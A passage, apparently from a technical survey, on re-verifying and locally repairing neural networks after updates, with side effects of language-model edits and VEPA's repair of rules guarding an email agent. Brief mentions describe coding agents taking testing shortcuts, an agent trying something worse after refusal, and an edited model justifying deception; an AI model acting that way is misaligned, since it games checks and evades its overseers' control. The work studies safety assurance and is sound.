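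Pruning and reordering mattered in most of these tests. Reusing the unpruned tree sped up verification of the 8-bit digit classifiers by factors of only 1.07 and 1.27, and slowed verification of the wider 8-bit photograph classifier to 0.75 times the original speed. On one 16-bit network, it gave a speed-up of 2.51, more than the maximum of two predicted by counting nodes. This may be because the computations did not all take the same time, or because the search from scratch built a larger tree.

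IVAN also works if the verifier splits the input region instead of the ReLUs, for example by cutting one input's range in half. Ugare and colleagues tried this on ACAS-XU, a set of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and got speed-ups of 9.5x with 16-bit compression and 3.1x with 8-bit.

A successor called Olive changes the order in which the verifier visits the old leaves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, point out that a search can stop as soon as it finds one real counterexample, so it should begin where one is most likely. Olive ranks each leaf by how low its old bound was and how deep it lies. Bounds are tighter deeper in the tree, so a low bound there is less likely to be a false alarm. One version always follows this ranking, and another sometimes visits lower-ranked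 leaves in case the old tree is misleading.

Olive was tested on 1,445 problems with 15 compressed or pruned image classifiers (pruning removes some of a network's weights). It clearly beat IVAN when the constraint failed and performed about as well when it held. This is expected because a proof has to cover every leaf, whatever order it checks them in. Olive is therefore most useful to a team that suspects an update has broken a constraint.

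*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) applies a similar ordering to verification from scratch. Improvements like this make it harder for incremental methods to outperform verification from scratch. IVAN's speed-ups are relative to the verifiers it was built on, so a team choosing a tool today would have to compare it with the best current verifier run from scratch.

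### Using the margin of the old proof

The old proof may also show the margin by which the constraint held. In the vehicle example, the speed never drops below 0.5, so a change that lowers it by at most 0.5 can't break the constraint.

Ugare and colleagues prove a result of this kind for updates that change only the last layer's weights. Let E be the change to those weights, and measure its size ‖E‖ as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The old tree still proves the constraint if

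‖E‖ ≤ LB / (‖C‖ · η).

LB is the smallest lower bound at any leaf. η is the maximum length the old bounds allow for a vector entering the last layer. C holds the coefficients that turn the network's outputs into the quantity that must not be negative. For the vehicle, LB is 0.5, and η and ‖C‖ are both 1, so any change of size 0.5 or less is safe. Compression changed the two output weights by 0.1 each, a change of size √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, so the team can accept the update without computing new bounds.

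Differential verification handles changes in any layer by bounding the difference between the two networks' outputs. Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced it in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff, and a follow-up, NeuroDiff, made it more scalable. For the vehicle, the difference is

y′ − y = −0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂.

Since h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, the speed changes by at most 0.1 in either direction. The old minimum was 0.5, so the new minimum is at least 0.4. The verifier can show this without splitting, but it has to analyze the difference between the two networks' speeds directly. Bounding each network separately without splitting would only show that each speed lies between −0.5 and 1.5, which allows them to differ by as much as 2.

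A single bound on the difference between the old and new networks' outputs can serve to re-check every constraint on the same input region, provided the old margins are known. The bound also shows how closely the new network preserves the old behaviour.

But successive updates can use up the margin. If a team makes six updates and can show only that each lowers the speed by at most 0.1, the guaranteed minimum falls from 0.5 to −0.1. The vehicle may still be safe, but the team needs a new proof to show it. If the old verifier recorded only "proved" and discarded the bounds, the team has no margin to start from. Ugare and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using IVAN to speed up differential verification when a team compares several updated versions with one original.

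### Proof templates

Another way to avoid repeating work is to stop partway through the network. Suppose a verifier has calculated an interval for the output of each neuron in layer k, and these intervals together form a box. If the verifier can prove that every point in the box leads to an acceptable output, the box can serve as a template. For a new problem, the verifier calculates intervals up to layer k and checks whether those at layer k all fit inside the template. If they do, the proof is finished.

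*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) uses templates to share proofs between different input regions of the same network. To show that no 2 × 2 patch can change the class of a 28 × 28 image, a verifier must check 27 × 27 = 729 patch positions, each a separate problem.

Fischer and colleagues built templates from proofs about small changes to all the pixels. A patch can change its four pixels completely, so its input region doesn't lie inside that of the original proof. But on a five-layer digit classifier, 61% of the sampled patches fitted inside the template after the first layer and 83% after the fifth. The researchers suggest this is partly because the later layers turn details of individual pixels into more general features. They also found that similar images can sometimes share templates.

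FANC, a 2022 system by three of IVAN's developers, carries templates over to a changed network. A template's proof depends on the weights in the network's later layers, so if the update changed any of them, the verifier has to prove the template again. Reusing templates can still save a lot of work, because one new proof may cover hundreds of patches. Ugare and colleagues note that FANC handles only certain constraints, such as those on patches, rotations and changes to a few pixels. It also uses an incomplete verifier, which can fail to prove a constraint that holds.

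Templates don't always save time. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speed-up. In a network with L layers, let ρ be the share of problems that fit a template after layer k, and let c be the cost of making and checking templates, as a share of the normal verification time. The speed-up is then

1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L).

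For a 7-layer network with a template after layer 2, a match rate of 80% and c = 0.1, the speed-up is about 1.9. If nothing matches, verification takes 10% longer with the template than without it. Templates at later layers usually have higher match rates, but they let the verifier skip less of the network.

The match rate depends heavily on how the network was trained. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within a problem, and each unstable ReLU makes the bounds looser. A template must account for every ReLU that is unstable in any of the problems it covers. If different problems make different ReLUs unstable, a template that covers all those problems is usually too loose to prove anything.

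Das and colleagues tested templates on networks of 1,400 to 8,448 neurons, with 750,000 problems per network. Templates at fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. Their tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample problems per image, then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. For one digit classifier, templates at the usual layers matched only 0.5% of the problems, and verification ran at 0.91 times its normal speed. FastCert found layers where templates matched 88.7%, which raised the speed to 1.17 times normal. On average, verification with FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as with templates at fixed layers. All these tests used unchanged networks, so they don't show how well the match rates would hold up after an update.

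### When the constraint changes

If the network stays the same, a verifier can keep learned conflicts, which work like the learned clauses described earlier. Each conflict is a combination of ReLU states (on or off) that can't occur in any counterexample. Elsaleh and colleagues store the conflicts in a SAT solver, which also infers the other ReLU states that follow from the choices made so far.

As with learned clauses, the new search has to be at least as strict as the old one. Let X be the input region and Y the set of forbidden outputs. The verifier searches for an input in X whose output lies in Y. Conflicts from an old search (X₁, Y₁) remain valid for a new search (X₂, Y₂) if

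the network is the same, X₂ ⊆ X₁ and Y₂ ⊆ Y₁.

Any counterexample in the new search would then also have been one in the old search, so any combination the old search ruled out stays ruled out.

A new safety rule usually fails this condition because it forbids more outputs, which makes Y larger. Suppose the vehicle's owners raise the minimum speed from 0 to 0.6. In the old search, the verifier found no counterexample with x ≥ 0 and none with x < 0. If it kept those two conflicts, it would skip both cases and wrongly conclude that the original network satisfies the new rule, even though the network's speed at x = 1 is only 0.5.

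| Change | Do old conflicts remain valid? | If the old constraint was proved, is a new search needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule forbids fewer outputs | yes | no |
| The input region shrinks | yes | no |
| The rule forbids more outputs | no | yes, unless the old margin is large enough |
| The input region grows | no | yes, for the added inputs |
| The weights change | no | yes, unless the old margin is large enough |

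If the conflicts remain valid and the old constraint was proved, the new constraint follows from the old one, so the conflicts aren't needed. They help only if the old search found a counterexample or ran out of time, and the team then tries a smaller region or a weaker rule.

In one experiment by Elsaleh and colleagues, the verifier searched for the largest change to an image's pixels that is certain to leave its class unchanged. Each attempt reused conflicts from earlier attempts that allowed larger changes. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, this reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The search finished in time for 185 of 1,000 images, up from 160.

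In another experiment, the problems came from training a neural network to certify that a spacecraft's docking controller is safe. When a search timed out, the verifier cut the input region in half and reused the conflicts on both halves. Over 491 problems that needed such cuts, this reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. The gain was much smaller when the task was to find which pixels are enough to determine a traffic sign's class. Reusing conflicts reduced the average answer from 849 pixels to 844, and only 70 of the 1,000 images could benefit. All three experiments narrowed the input region and did not change the forbidden outputs, so none tested a new rule.

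For a stricter rule, an old tree of splits could be more useful than old conflicts. Its leaves cover every input whatever the rule is, so a verifier could start from them and compute bounds for the new rule. But Ugare and colleagues tested their method only on changes to the network, so it isn't known how much time this would save.

### Network size and language models

The largest network in any of these experiments has 9,508 neurons, while large language models have billions of weights. Most of the methods also require an earlier proof, so making re-verification two or four times faster doesn't help if the first proof is infeasible. Even on the small digit classifier, Elsaleh and colleagues' method ran out of time for more than 800 of the 1,000 images.

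Language models also differ in structure. Many use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and Ugare and colleagues note that splitting on units such as sigmoids doesn't give a complete method. Attention, which combines information from different parts of a text, multiplies computed values, so fixing the state of every unit would not make the network linear. A new model generation may also have a different architecture, and then the old tree has no counterpart in the new network.

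The constraint would also be hard to state, because nobody has a precise description of every email that might persuade an agent to leak a contract. For an image, "each pixel changes by at most 2%" describes a precise region, although a proof for that region covers only that image. Constraints are easier to state for the aircraft networks, which have only a few numerical inputs, and one constraint can cover whole ranges of them.

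A company that retrains a small network with numerical inputs can therefore reuse an old proof to get a new one that is just as strong. If the company fine-tunes the language model in its email agent, it has no such proof to reuse, although the solver's result for the policy is still valid.

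## Local repair of neural networks and what it guarantees

When a verifier finds an input that breaks a safety constraint, retraining the network may correct that input and break others. Local repair tries to correct the specified failures and leave the rest of the network's behaviour as it was. A repair method can offer up to five guarantees:

- Soundness: the repaired network handles every specified failure correctly.
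- Completeness: the method finds a repair whenever one exists.
- Minimality: no other repair makes a smaller change, by some stated measure.
- Locality: the network's outputs elsewhere stay the same.
- Persistence: later repairs do not undo earlier ones.

*PRUNE* (2025) points out that ordinary retraining does not guarantee that existing errors will disappear or that new ones won't appear.

### Repair by linear programming

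A weight in a ReLU network helps determine which ReLUs are on, meaning they output a positive number, and also scales the numbers that flow through them. Changing a weight can switch some ReLUs on or off, so the output doesn't follow a single simple formula. This makes finding a repair NP-hard even within one layer, so no known method is fast in every case.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a decoupled network made of two copies of the original. The activation copy determines which ReLUs are on, and the value copy computes the output using those settings. Both copies start with the same weights, so the decoupled network initially behaves exactly like the original.

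The repair then changes one layer of the value copy. The ReLU settings stay fixed, so the output on an input x depends linearly on the change Δ to that layer's weights:

N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ.

Jₓ holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A requirement such as "the vehicle's speed at x = 1 must be at least 0" becomes a linear inequality in Δ. A linear programming solver finds the smallest Δ that satisfies all the inequalities, or proves that none exists.

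This works for any finite list of inputs and for almost any activation function. To repair infinitely many inputs at once, the network must be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. Its inputs fall into linear regions, within which each ReLU stays either on or off and the output is a linear function of the input. If the outputs at a region's corners satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so do the outputs everywhere between them. The repair doesn't move the regions' boundaries, so the solver only needs to enforce the inequalities at the corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired 100 lines of images this way, each running from a clear handwritten digit to a foggy version of it. The lines had 16,024 corners in total.

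The method is sound, and it is complete for the chosen layer of the decoupled network. If the solver finds no solution for one layer, repairing another may still work. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on a set of 752 photographs, about four-fifths of which the original network misclassified. They found repairs in seven of ten layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one.

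A repaired decoupled network can also have sudden jumps in its output. If the repair adds 0.1 to a ReLU's input x in the value copy, the activation copy still switches the ReLU on at x = 0, so its output jumps from 0 to 0.1 there. In a vehicle controller, a tiny drift in the lane could then cause a sudden change of speed.

### Why a small change to the weights can have large effects

The method minimizes the change to the weights, but even a small change to the weights can greatly alter the outputs. Suppose a network gives the input (a, b) the score 2a + b, and the score of (1, 1) must be lowered from 3 to at most 2. Lowering either weight by 1 does this with the smallest possible total change to the weights. If size is instead measured by the largest change to any one weight, the smallest repair lowers both weights by 0.5.

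| Input | Original: 2a + b | Lower a's weight: a + b | Lower b's weight: 2a | Lower both: 1.5a + 0.5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If another constraint requires (3, 0) to score at least 5, only the repair that lowers b's weight preserves it. The solver may return a different repair unless the specification includes that constraint.

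Counting the changed weights doesn't show how much a repair alters the network's behavior either. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) requires a patch to be small enough for the rest of the safety case to remain valid, and defines the repair problem as finding a patch that changes at most k weights. Two of the repairs above change only one weight, yet one of them halves the score at (3, 0). Recent work still uses measures of weight change. For example, a simple method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) minimizes the total change to the last layer's weights.

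Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, show that repairing a network's answers on a few inputs can greatly reduce its accuracy on others. They examined an earlier method from Goldberger and colleagues, which finds the smallest change to the output layer's weights that achieves the repair. The method was used to change a digit classifier's answers on images that the classifier's makers had planted as a watermark. Changing one answer reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8% to 87.5%, and changing 25 reduced it to 6.7%.

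### REASSURE

Fu and Li's own method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network whose output is zero almost everywhere outside the faulty region. The vehicle controller from the previous section shows how it works. In the version with a failure, the speed is

y = 1.5 − 1.6h₁ − 0.9h₂,

which falls to −0.1 at x = 1, so the vehicle reverses.

REASSURE first finds the linear region that contains the failure, here 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. It then uses linear programming to find a correction p(x), a linear function plus a constant, that makes every output in the region acceptable while keeping the largest value of p(x) there as small as possible. One solution is p(x) = 0.1.

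Next, it builds a support network g, which equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. A number γ sets how steeply g falls. With γ = 10, g reaches 0 at x = −0.1. REASSURE combines the two parts into the patch

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K),

where K is an upper bound on the size of p, here 0.1. Inside the region, g is 1 and the patch adds exactly p(x). Where g is 0, the patch adds nothing. Between x = −0.1 and x = 0, it adds an amount that grows from 0 to 0.1, which keeps the output free of jumps.

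Fu and Li's theorem on limited side effects states that, if γ is large enough, outputs stay unchanged in linear regions that don't touch the patched one, and neighbouring regions that satisfied the specification before still satisfy it, though their outputs may change. In the example, the vehicle speeds up slightly just to the left of x = 0 but still never reverses there.

The theorem covers only the specification used for the repair. Suppose the vehicle also has a speed limit of 1.5. Before the repair it obeys this limit, reaching exactly 1.5 at x = 0, but the patch raises its speed there to 1.6. If the team had included the limit in the specification, REASSURE could have chosen the correction 0.1x, which is no larger and satisfies both constraints.

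The theorem also doesn't specify how large γ has to be, and Fu and Li leave finding a lower bound to future work. A team that picks a value therefore has to check whether it was large enough.

The published proof also has a gap for networks with several outputs, because the patch formula shrinks each output's correction separately. Suppose the specification is y₁ ≤ 2y₂, the outputs just outside the patched region are (0, 0), and the correction at the border is (2, 1). Both (0, 0) and the fully corrected (2, 1) satisfy the specification. But with K = 6, the correction shrinks to (0.8, 0) where g = 0.8, which violates the specification. Increasing γ only moves that point closer to the border. A verifier should therefore check the neighbours of each patch.

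Persistence, a corollary of the theorem, means that a new patch elsewhere can't make a region that REASSURE has already patched fail, because that region already satisfies the specification. This guarantee has the same limits as the theorem. If two faulty regions share a border, adding both patches would apply two corrections at the border. REASSURE avoids this by applying one region's correction to both regions, then adding the difference between the two corrections in the other region.

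REASSURE is complete because it can add a correction for any faulty region, whatever the original weights are. For large enough γ, its repair is also minimal, meaning that no other ReLU network that satisfies the specification and is linear on the patched region has a smaller maximum output difference from the original. Both results require a piecewise-linear network, such as one built from ReLUs, convolutions and max-pooling.

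They also need a complete list of the faulty regions to make the whole constraint hold. A patch corrects undetected failures in the linear region it covers, but not in regions missing from the list. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a constraint on images may cover a very large number of regions. Its tool, PatchPro, uses a verifier to repair whole constraints instead. In one test on small photographs, it repaired every specified failure in about 34 minutes, with no loss of accuracy elsewhere. A competing training method also repaired them all but lost 46.8 percentage points of accuracy.

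### Repair rates, lost accuracy and time

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared linear programming with fine-tuning on three tasks. The third task was to repair an aircraft collision-avoidance network on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space.

| Task | Method | Failures corrected | Accuracy lost elsewhere, in points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs | Linear programming | all | 5.3 | 8.5 min |
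| 752 photographs | Fine-tuning | all | 13.4 to 15.4 | 82 to 153 min |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | Linear programming, layer 2 | all, along whole lines | 2.4 | 10.9 min |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | Linear programming, layer 3 | all, along whole lines | 5.9 | 18 s |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | Fine-tuning | all sampled points | 3.2 to 31.4 | 2 to 3 s |
| 10 aircraft slices | Linear programming | all, across whole slices | 0 | 21 s |
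| 10 aircraft slices | Fine-tuning | none: sampled failures rose from 3 to 181 | 11.9 | stopped after 78 min |

The figures for photographs are for the layer that lost the least accuracy. Trying every layer one after another took more than four hours.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the repaired aircraft network on 5,466 other inputs where the original had violated the safety constraint, and it still violated the constraint on 290 of them. The proof covers only the ten slices because computing the linear regions of a network this size was practical in at most two dimensions.

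Fu and Li tested both methods on similar tasks. The table gives the networks' accuracy after repair.

| Task | Before repair | REASSURE | Linear programming | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 digits | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% | 99.0% |
| 50 photographs | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 82.1% |
| 87 aircraft regions | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% | not tested | not tested |

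Every method corrected all the specified failures, except that retraining corrected only 96% of the photographs. REASSURE's accuracy gain on digits comes from the repaired images themselves, because the 100 failures were taken from the 10,000 test images. On the aircraft task, REASSURE took 2.5 seconds and linear programming took 26 seconds. Linear programming lost far more accuracy on photographs in Fu and Li's test than in Sotoudeh and Thakur's, perhaps partly because Fu and Li always repaired the last layer, while Sotoudeh and Thakur reported results for the best layer.

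On the aircraft task, Fu and Li also tested a constraint outside the specification. The repairs dealt with intruders approaching from the left, for which the network must advise "strong right". Fu and Li then checked 79 regions where the network had correctly advised "strong left" for intruders from the right. REASSURE broke this constraint in none of the regions. Linear programming broke it in up to 8% of them when applied to the first hidden layer, and in up to 66% when applied to the last layer.

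REASSURE's patches make a network larger. On the aircraft task, they added an average of 66 parameters per region, so patching all 87 regions added roughly 5,700 parameters to a network that originally had about 3,000.

For the photographs, Fu and Li started the patch at a late layer instead of at the input, which made it about a thousand times smaller. But the patch is then no longer local in the input space, because two very different images can produce similar activations at a late layer.

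### Which constraints need no new check

Soundness and locality save the most work after a repair, and they cover different constraints.

| Guarantee | Constraints that need no new check |
|---|---|
| Soundness | The specified constraint, on the specified inputs |
| Completeness | None |
| Minimality in weights | None |
| Minimality in outputs | None by itself, but a bound on the change covers constraints with a larger margin |
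| Locality | Any constraint on individual outputs, if none of the outputs it covers changed |
| Persistence | Constraints restored by earlier repairs, if the later repair's specification includes them |

The vehicle's patch changes the speed by at most 0.1, so by the margin argument from the previous section, it can't break a speed limit of 2, although it does break the limit of 1.5.

A proof also has to apply to the weights the team deploys. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round the result. Rounding is another update, so a network that barely satisfied the constraint before rounding may violate it afterwards.

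### Repairing a controller that acts over time

Locality concerns a network's outputs, but a vehicle's safety also depends on where those outputs take it. Suppose a patch makes a vehicle brake earlier at one spot and so enter the next bend more slowly than it ever had. The network's output for that slower speed hasn't changed, but the old check may never have covered that speed.

The faulty action may also come several steps before the failure. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car already going too fast to stop before an obstacle, so that correcting its action at that moment is too late.

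For each step, ReachECO calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach. If some state in the set leads to a violation, ReachECO searches for a safer action there. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches for an action that stays safe for one step longer. It keeps the requirements from all earlier repairs and looks for a controller that satisfies them together, so a later repair can't undo an earlier one.

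The controllers in ReachECO divide the input space into finitely many cells and choose one action for each. A patch changes the action in selected cells and leaves every other cell unchanged. Even though the patch is perfectly local, ReachECO verifies the system again from the earliest step the repair affected.

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound and always finishes. If it tries every available action, it is also complete relative to its approximation of how the system moves. But ReachECO certifies only that the system avoids unsafe states. A vehicle that stops forever in front of an obstacle could pass, so a response constraint such as "the vehicle eventually reaches its goal" needs a separate check.

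Sometimes the network stays the same but the constraint becomes stricter, for example because a new obstacle appears. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by repairing the proof. The old proof is a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe one. The controller never takes the system from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0, so the system never becomes unsafe.

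Lv and colleagues draw a box around the new obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside, they adapt an earlier certificate by changing its last layer, and change the controller too if necessary. The two certificates alone don't guarantee safety, because the system could leave the box in a state where the old B is above 0. The method also has to verify crossings into and out of the box.

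The repair succeeded for five new obstacles in each of four simulated systems. Lv and colleagues report that it was 17.3 times faster on average than retraining everything. But retraining finished within the two-hour limit in only three cases, where the repair was about 3, 22 and 26 times faster. After all five repairs, the controllers' performance was 16.2% lower on average than before the obstacles appeared.

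### Editing language models

Methods such as ROME and MEMIT edit a language model's weights to change particular facts. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as heuristic, with no formal guarantee of correctness. The paper's method repairs text classifiers built from Transformers, the architecture that language models also use.

WARP changes the layer just before the final one. It takes a repair set of texts to correct and a remain set of texts whose classification must not change. It then solves an optimization problem that treats the effect of a small weight change as linear. This is only approximately true, so WARP repeats the step, and Hsu and colleagues check the finished network directly. On two models, WARP corrected every text in the repair set and changed no classifications in the remain set.

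The preservation guarantee covers only the texts in the remain set. WARP may fine-tune the model briefly before the repair, and Hsu and colleagues choose the remain set using the fine-tuned model's answers. If fine-tuning broke a classification that the original model got right, the reported 100% doesn't reflect that loss.

Edits to larger models can have side effects far from their target. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. A model's internal representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. An edit that looks small overall can be large compared with the normal signal in one of the low-variation directions, and these distortions accumulate over successive edits.

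*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) shows that the damage can appear abruptly. For the larger of two Llama models, accuracy outside the edited subject was 63.0% after 10 physics edits but 24.7% after 100, so a team that stopped testing after 10 would have missed the drop. After 100 edits in biology, history or economics, accuracy was still about 63%.

A standard benchmark can also miss changes caused by an edit. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model after a ROME edit whose target facts included one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A benchmark based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no shift. In longer answers, the edited model often drifted into politics in Albania, Belarus or the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

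Without a proof of locality or persistence, a team has to test for both. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests edits that stop a model from reciting memorized text. It checks whether the edited model can still produce the same words in other contexts, how much its next-word probabilities change in random contexts, and how well it does on general benchmarks. To see whether damage accumulates, it applies 100 edits to one model without restoring the original weights and retests earlier edits along the way.

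The owners of the email agent would need tests of this kind if one language model serves as both controller and parser. Editing a fact about Albania could change how the model labels a contract, so they would have to repeat the parser's tests after such an edit.

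## Local repair of rules from observed failures

An explicit rule applies only to events that meet its condition, so editing it can change the policy's decisions only on those events, whereas an edit to a language model can affect its decisions on any event. Even so, a rule usually covers many events that nobody has seen yet, and whoever repairs it has seen only a few failures, so the repaired policy may decide the reported case correctly and get others wrong.

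Nguyen and colleagues built VEPA to repair rules while an agent is in use. A language model proposes edits, an ordinary program checks them, and a new rule takes effect only once enough labelled cases support it.

### From a failure to an edit

Suppose an employee complains that the email agent refused to send a confidential contract to a client, although a manager had approved it. The parser recorded this as event 7, which version 1 of the policy refused and a reviewer now labels "allow". VEPA learns from such labelled events. Labels are often scarce and unreliable. *LiSA* (2026), which describes an earlier adaptive guardrail, assumes that users report mistakes irregularly and sometimes wrongly.

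A VEPA patch is a sequence of edits of five types:

| Edit | When it helps | Example in the email policy |
|---|---|---|
| Add | No rule covers the failure | Add R5: allow if there is approval |
| Delete | A rule causes errors or duplicates others | Delete R3 |
| Rewrite | A condition is too broad or too narrow | Change R3 to R3′, which refuses only unapproved messages |
| Split | One rule covers cases that need different decisions | Replace R3 with R3′ and R7, which allows approved confidential mail to outsiders |
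| Merge | Several rules with the same decision can become one | Combine "allow if public and internal" and "allow if public and external" into R1 |

Each condition lists permitted or excluded values for some of the fields. Exclusions are risky because VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value. A rule that allows all data except "confidential" also allows data the parser could not classify, unless the rule excludes "unknown" as well.

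*AgentGuard* (2026) turns failures of coding agents into rules with five parts: the condition that triggers the rule, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and the stage of work at which to apply the rule. The exceptions keep a rule against a testing shortcut from blocking legitimate changes to the tests. Suggesting an alternative could reduce the risk, described earlier, that an agent tries something worse after being refused.

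### The conflict check

Suppose the language model first proposes adding R5 and leaves R3 as it is. Both rules then apply to event 7. In the email agent's own engine, the refusal would take precedence, so the employee's complaint would still apply. VEPA has no tie-breaking convention and rejects any policy with a conflict. It returns the two rules and event 7 to the model, which can rewrite R3 as R3′. R3′ applies only when there is no approval, so no event can match both R3′ and R5.

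The check compares, field by field, every pair of rules with opposite decisions. The fields and their values form a fixed, finite list, so the result holds for every event that a record can describe, including combinations of values that have never occurred. It still holds if VEPA switches some of the rules off, because removing a rule can't create a conflict.

A conflict-free policy can still be wrong. If the model instead proposed the external-mail update, which deletes R3 and adds R6 (allow if the recipient is external), the updated policy would pass the conflict check and repair event 7, but it would also release event 8.

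### Trading repairs against regressions

After each round of feedback, VEPA sorts the labelled events into two sets. The failure set F contains those that the old policy decided wrongly or left undecided, and the correct set C contains those it decided correctly. The regression set of a new policy π′ is the part of C that π′ no longer gets right:

Reg(π′) = {(e, y) ∈ C : π′(e) ≠ y},

where y is the label of event e. VEPA doesn't require this set to be empty. It gives each candidate policy a repair score, measured on F, and a retention score, measured on C. Both are F1 scores, averaged over the decisions "allow" and "refuse". For one decision,

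F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

TP counts the events that correctly received the decision, FP those that received it wrongly, and FN those that should have received it but did not.

VEPA tries up to 30 patches per update. It keeps a Pareto frontier of conflict-free candidates that no other candidate beats on one score without doing worse on the other. For each new patch, it picks a policy from the frontier, favouring those whose decisions differ from the rest. It then gives the language model that policy, its remaining failures, its regressions and any recent conflicts.

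At the end, VEPA takes the lower of each candidate's repair and retention scores and selects the candidate for which this is highest. If candidate A scores 0.90 for repair and 0.92 for retention, and candidate B scores 0.70 and 1.00, VEPA selects A, even though B breaks nothing. The old policy is also a candidate, but it scores 0 for repair because F consists of its own mistakes, so any candidate with two positive scores ranks above it.

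This trade-off is a poor fit for safety constraints because the scores treat a wrong permission and a wrong refusal alike. Fixing several annoying refusals can therefore offset a new permission that leaks documents. A team can avoid this by requiring every candidate to meet its safety constraint, just as every candidate must be free of conflicts. The solver query described earlier would then reject the external-mail update because of event 8.

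The stored cases may not reveal the problem. If no labelled case in C is an unapproved confidential message to an outsider, the external-mail update has an empty regression set and gets the same two scores as the safe approved-mail update.

In a test that mixed three benchmarks, 3.8% of previously correct decisions became wrong after VEPA's updates, compared with 8.5% for LiSA and 12.7% for RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm from 1995. Nguyen and colleagues counted only cases that every method had decided correctly before adapting. These were probably the easier ones, so the rate over all previously correct cases may be higher.

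*Persona Guardrail* (2026) treats some of its cases more strictly. It keeps a "golden" set of curated, unambiguous behaviours that must not regress, and if a candidate policy fails its checks, the old policy stays in force. A team could include an example of event 8 in such a set even if nobody has tried to send one.

### The evidence gate

A rule that passes these checks may still fit only the few cases that prompted it. VEPA therefore activates a rule only if its estimated error rate is low enough. The error rate q is the chance that the rule's decision is wrong on an event that meets its condition. A labelled event in the rule's scope supports the rule if its label agrees with the rule's decision, and contradicts it otherwise.

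Before seeing any evidence, suppose every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is a uniform prior. After s supporting cases and c contradictions, Bayes' rule gives q the distribution Beta(1 + c, 1 + s). With no contradictions, the probability that q exceeds some value u is

(1 − u)^(s + 1).

Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound that q stays below with 95% probability:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

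Twenty supporting cases give u = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133, so the rule could still be wrong about 13% of the time. Getting u below 10% takes 28 supporting cases, or 44 if one other case contradicts the rule.

VEPA's own gate is much looser. It uses the same prior but requires only that the median of the distribution be at most 5%.

| Supporting cases, no contradiction | Median estimate of the error rate | 95% upper bound |
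|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| 28 | 2.4% | 9.8% |
| 58 | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Thirteen supporting cases are enough to activate a rule in VEPA. At that point, the probability that the rule's error rate exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 cases, and two raise it to about 51. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that the policy could grow quickly from few labels, and they say it is not meant as a conservative bound.

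Even a 95% bound would be optimistic, because VEPA may count the same cases that led the language model to propose the rule. VEPA also repeats the test after every round, so a bad rule has several chances to pass by luck. A stricter gate could count only cases that arrive after the rule is written, but rules would then take longer to become active.

The evidence can also come from the wrong part of a rule's scope. R6 covers events 3, 4, 7 and 8, so 13 labelled messages carrying public brochures to customers would activate it, even though none contained confidential data. R7 covers only event 7, so all of its evidence is relevant, but the company may wait a long time for 13 approved confidential messages.

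When VEPA rewrites a rule, it discards the old rule's case count and recounts the stored cases under the new condition. R3′ covers only event 8, and it stays inactive if fewer than 13 stored cases are of that kind. In that case, event 8 matches no active rule and goes to the system's fallback. This is harmless if the fallback is the email agent's default refusal. In one version of VEPA, however, the fallback is a language model, so repairing event 7 would have replaced a firm refusal of event 8 with the model's judgment.

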